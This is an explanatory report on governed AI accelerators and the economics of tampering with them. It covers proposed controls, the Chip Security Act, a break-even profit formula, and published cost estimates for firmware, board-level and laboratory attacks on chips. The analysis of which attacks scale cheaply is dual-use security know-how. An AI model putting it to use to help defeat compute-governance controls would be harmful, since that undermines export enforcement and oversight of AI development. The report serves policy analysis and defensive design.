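# Comparing the cost of tampering with governed AI chips and the value of the compute it unlocks

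## What is a governed AI chip, and why would anyone tamper with it?

A governed AI chip, or governed accelerator, is an AI processor with a built-in control that limits, reports or proves something about its use. The control might perform governance functions such as reporting which country the chip is in or halting the chip when a license runs out. Tampering is any physical, software or firmware act by which the chip's holder defeats a governance function. Firmware is the low-level software that operates the device. Most of these controls are still designs. But as of early December 2026, the US Congress is close to requiring some way of tracking exported AI chips, and Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, has said it will impose its own tracking software on some customers.

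### Why governments want a control inside the chip

An AI accelerator performs many multiplications and additions at once, and those make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and training a large model takes many of them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses this threshold to show that regulators have come to treat computation as a stand-in for capability. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator of the past few years, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, and a big training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need roughly 800 years to reach the European threshold, and 10,000 would need about a month. Leading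 developers use far more than that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of more than 100,000 H100s, a figure that is already dated.

This demand for hardware gives governments a means of control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. Very few companies can make advanced chips. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies crucial machines, and all three are in the United States or countries friendly to it. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them affects little else.

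The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions apply at the point of sale, but enforcing them requires someone to check who is using a chip a year later and to notice if a buyer in a third country has passed it on. Ansari observes that the export controls themselves provide no way to do either, and smugglers have taken advantage of this. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A control built into the chip would stay with it after it was sold or resold.

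Verifying a chip's location could also help chipmakers sell to more countries, because a government worried about smuggling through a third country would have less reason to ban all sales there. O'Gara and colleagues think this might persuade chipmakers to support the controls, but they add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the controls before rolling back export rules.

### The proposed controls

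Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. In the version that legislators mention most, a trusted server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time t means the chip is at most ct/2 from the server, where c is the speed of light. A 10-millisecond reply puts it within 1,500 kilometers. Real networks are slower than light, which makes the bound loose. A holder can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer. The scheme depends on the key staying inside the chip, because if another device can sign on the chip's behalf, the timing locates that device instead.

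Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it has an unexpired license. The chip generates a fresh random number, the licensing authority signs a license containing that number and a usage allowance, and the chip checks the signature before it computes. The allowance then counts down, and when it reaches zero the chip stops until it receives a new license. The random number prevents the holder from reusing an old license. "Offline" means that the chip needs no standing internet connection, since the license can arrive by any route.

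Computation metering counts the operations a chip performs. A regulator could add up the counts across a data center and compare the total with a legal threshold such as Europe's. Some proposals would also have the chip halt at a fixed cap, which would make the meter work like a license.

Workload attestation is a signed report on what the chip has been doing, including how much computation a training run used, on what data, and with which techniques. It is hard to prove these things to an outsider without handing over the model or the data, and cryptography is meant to solve that problem. A cruder method already works without any change to the chip. Ansari reports that software that reads power draw and network traffic can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested this method against an operator who disguises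 the work.

Limits on chip-to-chip networking work because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators exchanging data at very high speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypting the links between chips, so that each chip communicates only with other chips it can identify. That would let an owner prove how a cluster is wired and let an authority cap the number of chips that can join one. Capped chips would still be useful for small jobs.

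What a holder gains by defeating these functions varies a good deal. A false location report hides the location of a chip that already works at full speed, while a forged license can make a disabled chip work.

### What exists and what is only a design

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that the ones an international treaty would most need are the least mature. Computation metering is one example. The H100 already has a meter of sorts, in its counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But engineers built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. A meter that could resist tampering by its owner falls under "requires R&D". Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop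 such controls fully, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread.

Two designs for the tougher kind of control recur in the literature, and they place the defense in different spots. FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, adds a second processor beside the AI chip and seals it in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors every instruction and all data going to and from the accelerator, so it can enforce whatever rule its software contains, including counting operations without counting the same work twice. The design leaves a single boundary for engineers to harden and for attackers to get through. Nobody has yet published how much routing all of a chip's traffic past the guarantee processor slows the chip.

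The embedded off-switch, proposed by James Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the accelerator itself. Each block checks licenses independently and controls circuitry the chip needs to work. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design's strength is redundancy, since disabling one block gains an attacker nothing while the others still work. Its weakness, in Ansari's comparison, is physical exposure, because the blocks lie across the chip's surface with no enclosure around them. Identical blocks could also share a flaw, which would make the redundancy much less useful than the number 10,000 suggests.

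Customers can already install something much more modest. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported last December that Nvidia had built location software for its GPUs as an optional update. The software uses the chips' "confidential computing" features, which protect data and code while the chip is using them. Nvidia said at the time that the software had no kill switch, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) noted. The product, Fleet Intelligence, also checks cryptographically that a GPU is running approved firmware, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. So a form of attestation exists today, but it verifies the state of the device, not what a training run did.

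On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, will use the records in its audits. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that it reverses the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence currently covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about the size of the single large training cluster in O'Gara and colleagues' example, so most of the world's accelerators are still not covered.

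### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by voice vote in March 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require exported advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for checking whether they have ended up somewhere they should not be.

In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) proposed a version of the bill in June for the House's annual defense legislation. His amendment defines the term to include periodic on-site audits and attestations by a trusted American company, as well as software, firmware and hardware. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO (2026), read the committee's bill the same way and expected the whole program to need ten extra officials and cost $12 million through 2031. Huizenga's version explicitly does not direct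 the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a set area), or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. If Commerce accepted audits instead, an exported chip could satisfy the law without being a governed accelerator. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a holder with notice could hide problems before the auditors come.

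The duty to report tampering has weakened over time. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website required license holders to promptly report any credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to. The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, instead required a future Commerce Department rule to include this duty. Under the Huizenga amendment, the rule "may" include it. All these versions define tampering broadly enough to cover spoofing a location as well as disabling a mechanism.

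The same amendment would require the Commerce Department to assess methods of preventing tampering, first within two years of enactment and then every year for three years. The assessment would have to include an estimate of the cost of defeating those methods at scale. If Congress enacts that wording in December 2026, the first official estimate would be due by December 2028. The department could then take up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms, so the requirement could come as late as the end of 2030.

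In early December 2026 the Act was not yet law, but its prospects had improved sharply. In July legislators moved to fold it and two other chip measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval the three measures needed, and the combined defense package was expected within days. One of the companion bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least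 18 months. The final wording on tampering could still follow the March text, the June text or neither.

### Who would tamper

The more a control can do, the more the chip's holder may gain by removing it. A cloud company might want to rent out chips that its license no longer covers. A smuggler might want a chip in Shenzhen to report that it is in Singapore. A government under export controls might want a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Ansari divides such adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states.

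Commercial attackers, such as cloud providers and resellers, are the easiest to reason about. They want money, have other ways of making it, and could lose their business if the scheme were discovered. Well-resourced non-state actors, such as large criminal organizations, may have plenty of money and little fear of regulators, but they have to recruit people who can attack modern chips. A state may already employ such people and own the laboratories they work in. It may also want the compute for military or strategic reasons that rental prices don't reflect.

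Ansari doubts that any chip can be made secure against every attacker in that range, and argues instead for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack may succeed but leaves traces an inspector can later find. The proposal follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose seals on nuclear material reveal an intrusion but are not strong enough to prevent one. Because the approach depends on inspection, it could restrain a cloud company that expects an audit, but would do little about a chip that has already disappeared into a country where no auditor will see it.

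Where nobody will inspect the chips, the only protection is how hard the control is to break. An attacker has to pay for equipment, specialists and ruined chips, and has to wait while the hardware loses value. In return, the attacker gets compute that the control would have withheld. The question is whether breaking the control costs more than that compute is worth.

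## When does tampering pay?

For an attacker who wants money, tampering pays when the extra income from the unlocked chips exceeds what the attacker spends and risks to unlock them. Some of the spending happens once, when someone works out how to defeat the control, and the rest recurs with every chip. An estimate should count these two costs separately, because a control that is very expensive to break the first time can be almost free to break on later chips.

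### The profit formula

The comparison uses eight quantities. The illustrative values in the last column make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real chip.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| F | One-time cost: finding and developing a working attack | $20 million |
| c | Per-chip cost: applying the known attack to one more chip | $2,000 |
| s | Share of chips that survive the attack | 0.9 |
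| V | Unlocked value: what a chip yields after tampering, minus what it would have yielded with the control intact | $100,000 |
| K | Price of a destroyed chip | $40,000 |
| q | Chance that someone catches the attacker | 0 |
| L | The attacker's loss if caught | Any, since q is 0 |
| N | Number of chips the attacker holds | Varies |

Start with a single chip. The attack succeeds with probability s and then yields V, which is worth sV on average. The attacker pays c whether or not it succeeds. With probability 1 − s the attack ruins the chip, and the attacker is out K. The expected gain on each chip, or margin, is therefore sV − c − (1 − s)K. Multiplying by the number of chips and subtracting the one-time cost and the expected penalty gives

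Profit = N(sV − c − (1 − s)K) − F − qL.

Setting the profit to zero and solving for N gives the break-even fleet, the smallest number of chips at which tampering repays its one-time cost:

N* = (F + qL) / (sV − c − (1 − s)K).

The result is meaningful only if the margin per chip is positive, because an attacker who loses money on each chip will lose more by attacking more chips.

V depends on what the control was blocking. For a chip stopped by an expired license, V is nearly everything the chip could earn. V falls the longer an attack takes, and it can't exceed what the attacker would have to pay for similar compute from another source.

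### A worked example

With the illustrative values, the average chip brings in $90,000. Subtracting $2,000 for the attack and $4,000 for the risk of ruining the chip leaves a margin of $84,000. At that margin, an attacker needs at least 239 chips to recover the fixed cost of $20 million. An attacker with 100 chips would lose $11.6 million, while one with 10,000 would make $820 million.

Changing one cost at a time produces very different results:

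| One-time cost | Per-chip cost | Margin per chip | Break-even fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2,000 | $84,000 | 239 |
| $200 million | $2,000 | $84,000 | 2,381 |
| $1 billion | $2,000 | $84,000 | 11,905 |
| $20 million | $50,000 | $36,000 | 556 |
| $20 million | $80,000 | $6,000 | 3,334 |
| $20 million | Above $86,000 | Negative | None |

A high one-time cost deters only owners of small fleets. At $1 billion, the attack would still be very profitable for the owner of a 100,000-chip training cluster, and only a one-time cost above $8.4 billion would deter them. A per-chip cost above $86,000 deters attackers at any scale, whether they have ten chips or a million. Ruined chips have the same effect as a per-chip cost. If the share of chips that survive tampering drops from 90 percent to below 30 percent, the profit disappears even though each attempt still costs only $2,000.

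Punishment can add a fixed cost or one that grows with the fleet. A 20 percent chance of a $100 million fine adds $20 million to the attacker's expected costs, which doubles the break-even fleet to 477 chips but barely affects a large operator. With confiscation, the loss grows with the fleet. If attackers who were caught lost every chip before it had earned anything, tampering would not pay at any scale once the chance of getting caught passed two-thirds.

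### What makes a break cheap to repeat

The per-chip cost of tampering depends heavily on whether the chips share a secret key or a firmware flaw. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson compares the cards that decode satellite television with the chips in bank cards. Pay-TV cards often share one secret key, so a pirate who extracts it from a single card can make any number of forgeries. A thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from that one account. The laboratory work may be equally hard, but the bank thief has to repeat it for every card. Governed chips with individual keys resemble bank cards, unless they all run firmware with the same flaw.

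Ansari uses this difference to argue that a state's physical attacks on chips would not scale. A state laboratory can edit the circuits of individual chips, but Ansari considers it "economically implausible" to do so for thousands. Ansari doesn't give the cost per chip that this conclusion depends on. At $20,000 a chip, the attacker in the worked example would still break even at 304 chips. Ansari worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture, because a single effort would put it in every chip in a production run.

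The embedded off-switch's redundancy means that an attacker has to start again with each chip. Suppose an attacker has to bypass 10,000 blocks, and each bypass has a 99.99 percent chance of leaving the chip working. Only 37 percent of chips would survive all the bypasses. At 99.9 percent per block, about one chip in 22,000 would survive.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) wants the design to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main attacker he considers is a covert, non-state project with about $1 billion. With the illustrative values, an attack that cost the full $1 billion to develop would break even at 11,905 chips, slightly above his 10,000-chip threshold. Development cost alone therefore does little to deter tampering with much larger fleets.

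A thief who stole the keys used to sign the licenses could authorize every chip at almost no cost per chip, however many blocks each one contained. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit how many chips one theft can unlock. If stealing a key cost $1 billion and each batch had 10,000 chips, the thief in the worked example would lose money.

The requirements for FlexHEG, the design that seals a second processor in an enclosure, make a similar distinction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls for security against attacks that leave the device unopened, because those are the ones that scale. For attacks that open the device, it calls for resistance backed by one of two deterrents. Tamper evidence raises q, which discourages an attacker who needs to stay hidden. An enclosure that permanently disables the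 accelerator lowers s, which discourages an attacker who doesn't care about getting caught.

Microsoft applied this kind of reasoning to the Xbox One, a mass-market game console whose likely attackers are owners who want free games. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarizes a talk by Tony Chen, Microsoft wanted a hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. The designers assumed that owners would not spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chipmakers use to analyze their own products. They didn't need the console to be unbreakable. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relays a report of a complete compromise that Microsoft can't patch because the weakness is in the silicon. A break that late does little damage to a games business, since the console was by then more than 12 years old and its successor had been on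 sale for over five years.

### Schechter's cost to break

The idea of rating a system by what an attacker must spend comes from the economics of computer security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed the "cost to break" as a number buyers could use to compare products, and defined it as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in the system. Cryptographers already judged ciphers in roughly this way. A system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from an attacker who wants money.

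Schechter noted in a footnote that the example assumes the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attack that costs $1,000, yields $100 each time and costs nothing to repeat breaks even with a fleet of ten. The cost to break combines discovery with first use, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the second use. Chosen Plaintext's *attack cost too low* (2015) illustrates the problem with an attack that costs $1 million against one target and $1.01 million against two. Adding the second target costs only $10,000, so an attacker who has already paid for the first will include a second worth $100,000, even though the average cost of $505,000 per target makes it look safe.

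Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, extended the idea to software that many organizations install. They argued that an organization is wrong to compare the cost of an attack with only its own losses, because the thief also counts everyone else's. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) adds that an attack on a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers tend to leave niche software alone. Nvidia's data center chips, by contrast, are among the most popular in their market.

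Schechter and Smith also calculated that if each use of an attack might expose it and lead to a repair, the attack is worth the expected profit from one use divided by the chance of exposure. In the worked example, an attack that earns $84,000 per chip is worth less than its $20 million development cost if each use has more than about a 1-in-238 chance of exposing it. This risk deters attackers only if the repair reaches the chips, and a holder who keeps them in a private building may be able to refuse a firmware update.

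Schechter and Smith assume that thieves are outsiders who never attack when they expect to lose money. The expected penalty, qL in the formula above, comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which they credit as the foundation of their own. They warn that other adversaries behave differently. Terrorists benefit from damage even if they steal nothing, and probably feel they have less to lose if caught. A business competitor may care about a single target and have no interest in spreading the cost of an attack over many.

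Later work on profit-seeking attackers uses much the same accounting. In *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017), the attacker's payoff is the ransom times the expected number of victims who pay, minus a cost for each unit of attack effort and a fixed cost for developing the malware.

### Gordon and Loeb on how much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, took the defender's side and asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and S(z) the chance after it spends z. Let D be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The firm's net benefit is

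(v − S(z))D − z,

and it should keep spending until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical examples, a successful attack would cost a firm $400,000 and is certain to happen without more protection. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of success, which cuts the expected loss by $200,000. Spending another $200,000 would halve the chance again but cut the expected loss by only $100,000 more, so the firm should stop at $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of functions relating security spending to the chance of a successful attack, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without added protection.

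The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a new paper in which Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou still recommend the 37 percent ceiling, here for companies facing AI-driven attacks. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that mathematicians have extended the result to many more functions, but that Willemson and Hausken found cases where it fails.

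The 37 percent figure should not be treated as a cap on spending for tamper resistance. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack constant, but a profit-seeking holder of governed chips will not attack if protection makes tampering unprofitable. They also assume that each extra dollar of protection adds a little less than the one before. In the worked example, raising the per-chip cost from $2,000 to $9,000 moves the break-even fleet only from 239 to 260, while raising it from $80,000 to $87,000 ends the attack altogether. Finally, their model assumes a risk-neutral firm and excludes national assets and catastrophic losses, so it was not built for AI chips that governments restrict on grounds of national security.

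### Where the formula is weak

F is the hardest number to know. Attackers have to pay for research before they find out whether it works. If only one research project in four succeeds, the break-even fleet in the worked example rises from 239 to 953. For the defender, the difficulty is predicting the cheapest route that any attacker will find.

People have misjudged the cost of tampering before. Anderson recalls a smart card salesman who assured him in 1986 that the product must be secure because the machinery to make it cost $20 million, but attackers did not need to buy that machinery. Anderson writes that the equipment for reconstructing a chip's circuits can now be rented, and that the scarce resource is people who know how to use it.

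A security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. Banks and others use these hardened devices to guard cryptographic keys. Anderson and his students worked on one IBM module from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its physical defenses, but they found sequences of ordinary software commands that made its banking application leak keys. An estimate of F based on the price of a laboratory attack would have been far too high.

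Schechter proposed using rewards to measure the cost of breaking a system. If a tester sells a working attack for $1 million, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost is at most $1 million. If the manufacturer offers $1 million for every new flaw, repairs each one and eventually gets no more reports, the cost is probably at least that much. A chipmaker could easily use the first method. The second is harder to apply to chips already in customers' hands, since some flaws are in the silicon and can't be repaired. It also doesn't account for laboratories that work for a government and wouldn't sell a flaw at any price the chipmaker is likely to offer.

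The formula also assumes that each attacker pays for its own research, but a specialist could develop an attack once and sell it to many chip owners. If ten companies had 50 governed chips each, none would have the 239 needed to justify developing the attack alone. But each could gain $4.2 million from using it, so a specialist who charged them $3 million apiece would collect $30 million for $20 million of work. The 239-chip threshold then applies to the combined chips of everyone who might buy the attack. Pay-TV pirates operated this way, selling forged cards openly in countries such as Canada, which didn't outlaw the trade until 2002. Console owners have paid around $50 for ready-made chips that defeat copy protection.

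Some people will even do the research unpaid. When British satellite broadcasts of *Star Trek* were suddenly encrypted in 1993, viewers in Germany couldn't buy access legally at any price, and Anderson says this led many students to look for weaknesses. If someone publishes a working attack, F falls to almost zero for everyone else. Publication lowers the per-chip cost less, provided the attack still requires skilled work on each chip.

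Finally, the gain may not grow with the number of chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that getting a powerful AI model out of a controlled system may require compromising only one device. If that model is worth $100 million to the thief, a per-chip cost of $86,000 is trivial, and the one-time cost becomes the main financial obstacle. This reverses the conclusion of the worked example. Controls meant to keep models from leaking therefore need a different kind of protection than controls meant to limit the use of large fleets.

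When the attacker is a state with military aims, its capabilities and budget may predict whether it will tamper better than the profit it could make. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if defeating it is beyond the capabilities and budget of every relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant if it is beyond the budgets of only some.

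## What does it cost to break a protected chip?

Nobody has published a cost for breaking a purpose-built governed accelerator, because nobody has deployed one. The closest evidence comes from smart cards, phones, banks' security modules and gaming graphics cards. Attackers can repeat many known attacks on these with about $1,000 of equipment, and can rent laboratory tools for $100 to $300 an hour. Finding a new attack costs far more, mostly because it takes scarce experts months or years. But once someone has a firmware exploit or a stolen signing key, using it on another chip costs almost nothing.

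| Attack | Equipment | Time to develop | Skill | Ruined samples | What carries over to the next chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software or firmware flaw | Often just a computer | Months to years | Expert to find, little to reuse | Few or none | Nearly everything |
| Board-level attack | About $1,000 and up | Months | Skilled electronics work | Some | The method, but someone has to handle each chip |
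| Laboratory attack on the silicon | $100,000 to $2 million, or $100 to $300 an hour | A year or more | Specialist team | Likely | The knowledge, but not the physical work |
| Stolen signing key | No published price | Varies | Hacking, bribery or burglary | None | Everything |

The dollar figures are published estimates for other kinds of chip. The remaining entries are rougher.

### Software and firmware flaws

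The main cost of a software attack is the labor of finding a flaw in the code. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes two researchers who in 2019 studied a hardware security module through an emulator, a software imitation of the device that its maker supplied to developers. They found a flaw that let them install their own firmware on the real device and download all its secrets.

Experts disagree about how exposed AI chips are to this kind of attack. Ansari expects commercial attackers to rely on it, but thinks existing techniques could in principle keep them out, such as having the chip reject firmware its maker hasn't signed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic. Many security experts interviewed for it wanted chips to have a separate region used only for security, since a simple part is easier to secure. Leading AI chips don't have one, and Nvidia's GPUs use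 a processor that also handles other tasks. Without a major effort, which might mean replacing millions of chips, on-chip controls will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair.

Petrie and Aarne report some reason for optimism, which is that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on its GPUs' built-in processors. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the logic meets a specification, so it doesn't cover anything outside that specification. The IBM module that Anderson's group attacked also had a formally verified operating system, but the banking application running on it still leaked keys.

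Because a firmware exploit works on every chip running the same firmware version, an attacker who spent $1 million developing one would break even at ten chips if each was worth $100,000. Petrie and Aarne also point out that a company might find or buy a firmware flaw because it offers plausible deniability. Physically altered chips would be harder to explain to an inspector.

### Cheap equipment at the circuit board

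An attacker with physical access to a device can do more than one who can only send it commands. One broad class of attack disturbs a chip at a critical moment to cause an error, such as skipping a security check. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) summarizes a survey which found that many of these attacks could be repeated with roughly $1,000 of equipment. Methods that use light or electromagnetic pulses often require more money and expertise.

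The $1,000 figure is the cost of repeating an attack that someone has already worked out. It excludes the researchers' time and the devices they damaged while developing the attack, so it is not the one-time cost.

In 2025 academic researchers used low-cost equipment to weaken confidential-computing protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, in some cases making false attestations possible (Wombatech, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, 2025). These attacks are the closest published evidence on governed accelerators, since Nvidia's location software relies on the same family of features. Nvidia designed those features for cloud customers who share hardware. Ansari cites a RAND report's finding that on the H100 the features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

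Anderson describes how a leading expert took about five months to develop an attack on an iPhone. In March 2016 the director of the FBI said that the bureau couldn't unlock a dead attacker's iPhone without Apple's help. Anderson's colleague Sergei Skorobogatov set out to prove him wrong and had a working attack on that model by August. The attack let him keep guessing the passcode after the phone would normally have locked him out, but anyone using the method would have to take apart each phone separately.

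Per-chip costs drop further if someone can turn an attack into a part that a technician can install, as console pirates did with their $50 chips. AI servers are expensive and densely packed, so even a simple installation would take some care. But at $1,000 or $2,000 a chip, the attack would cost little compared with a $100,000 payoff.

### Laboratory work on the silicon

Laboratory attacks read or alter the circuits of the chip itself. The tools are expensive to buy:

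- Attacks using ion beams, which can cut and rebuild tiny circuits, cost at least $100,000, according to *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021).
- Optical tools that can read secrets from a working chip cost around $1 million, or $100,000 for a simpler setup, according to *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021).
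- Equipment for physically reverse engineering a chip costs $500,000 to $2 million, according to a rough estimate in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip that is hard to copy AI models from.

Few attackers need to buy these machines, however. Semiconductor firms use them to find manufacturing faults, and universities use them for research. Anderson says an ion-beam workstation rents for about $100 an hour, and the optical setup costs about $300 an hour with an operator. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* gives $5,000 to $10,000 a day for a whole facility. In 1991 IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations, and assumed that only funded organizations would have the most advanced tools. Anderson considers the scheme dated because clever outsiders now rent those tools.

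Skill is harder to rent. Anderson wrote in 2007 that breaking a good smart card could take a year and more than $1 million, with "no certainty of success". By 2019, Chinese firms were charging 30 cents per logic gate (a basic circuit element) to reconstruct a chip's design, or about $30,000 for a typical smart card. Once the design has been reconstructed, cloning another card of the same type costs only as much as reading out its memory. Anderson expected the price of cloning a card to keep falling, perhaps to a few thousand dollars.

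AI chips may not follow that trend. Smart cards became cheaper to attack partly because laboratory tools improved while the cards' circuits stayed at about 100 nanometers. AI chips use the most advanced manufacturing available, so their circuits keep shrinking as the tools improve. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are getting cheaper, but that finer features and additional layers of wiring make a particular circuit harder to find and reach. As of 2021, nobody had publicly disclosed an ion-beam attack on the main processor of a phone, which is much closer to an AI chip than a smart card is.

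Larger chips are also harder to reverse-engineer. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 20 billion gates at four transistors each, so reconstructing all of it at 30 cents a gate would cost $6 billion. An attacker would need only the security circuits, but would first have to find them. Sony took advantage of this in the PlayStation 2, released in 2000, by having the graphics chip check whether accessories were genuine. Anderson says rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up.

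Opening a chip can destroy it, and AI chips cost much more to replace than smart cards. At $40,000 per accelerator, ruining 25 of them while learning would cost $1 million, as much as the full optical setup. Salaries would probably cost more than either. Ten specialists paid $400,000 a year would cost $8 million over two years. With $2 million of equipment and $1 million of samples, the project would cost $11 million before allowing for failed attempts. These staffing numbers are guesses, but a one-time cost in the tens of millions of dollars seems reasonable for a laboratory attack on an AI chip.

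A chip in a very good enclosure could cost more to break. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in April 2025 with the highest rating under the US government's standard for security modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. This doesn't tell us how much breaking one would cost, since a government that had done it would have good reason to keep quiet. Chipmakers also can't simply copy the enclosures, because AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need to shed the heat. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers have not extensively tested existing protections on chips of this kind.

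### Why laboratory attacks scale badly

According to Petrie and Aarne, how well a physical attack scales depends on its success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and money each chip takes. Hourly prices alone don't make large-scale tampering uneconomical. If a chip's control depended on a single circuit that a technician could bypass in eight hours with a $300-an-hour machine, the machine time would cost $2,400 per chip, a small fraction of a $100,000 payoff.

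Speed is the bigger problem. One machine running day and night would get through about 1,100 chips a year, so 10,000 chips would take nine years. Nine machines could do the work in about a year, but the attacker would need trained operators for all of them, and any outside laboratory might wonder why a customer was sending in thousands of AI chips. In the worked example, ruined chips would cost an average of $4,000 per attempt, which is more than the laboratory time would cost.

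Ansari's judgment that editing thousands of chips is "economically implausible" may therefore be too strong for a control with a single weak point. The judgment is much more convincing if each chip takes weeks of work instead of hours.

### Thousands of blocks on every chip

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to multiply the work of breaking each chip, because an attacker has to bypass the switch's thousands of blocks without damaging the functions they control, such as addition or data routing.

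If a chip needed 10,000 bypasses and each took an hour on an ion beam machine at $100 an hour, tampering with that chip would cost $1 million and occupy the machine for 417 days. Even at six minutes per bypass, it would cost $100,000, which is more than the $86,000 at which tampering stops being profitable in the worked example.

Petrie writes in the paper's introduction that the attacker must defeat all the blocks, but later writes that a majority is enough. If half were enough, the six-minute attack would cost $50,000 per chip. But each bypass could also ruin the chip. If the chance of that were 1 in 10,000, only 61 percent of chips would survive 5,000 bypasses, and the attacker would still lose about $5,000 on the average chip. The design is promising, though its advantage could disappear if attackers got much faster or more precise.

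The number of bypasses an attacker would need seems a stronger defense than the small size of a chip's features. Petrie also argues that the features of advanced chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve, but names like "5-nanometer" no longer describe the size of any particular feature, and the wires on such chips are tens of nanometers apart. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* gives the precision of the best tools as about 2.5 nanometers.

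The main version of the off-switch also stores no secrets. Each block contains only the licensing authority's public key, which can check a signature but not create one. An attacker could reconstruct a block's design, perhaps for a few thousand dollars at smart card prices, and still be unable to forge a license.

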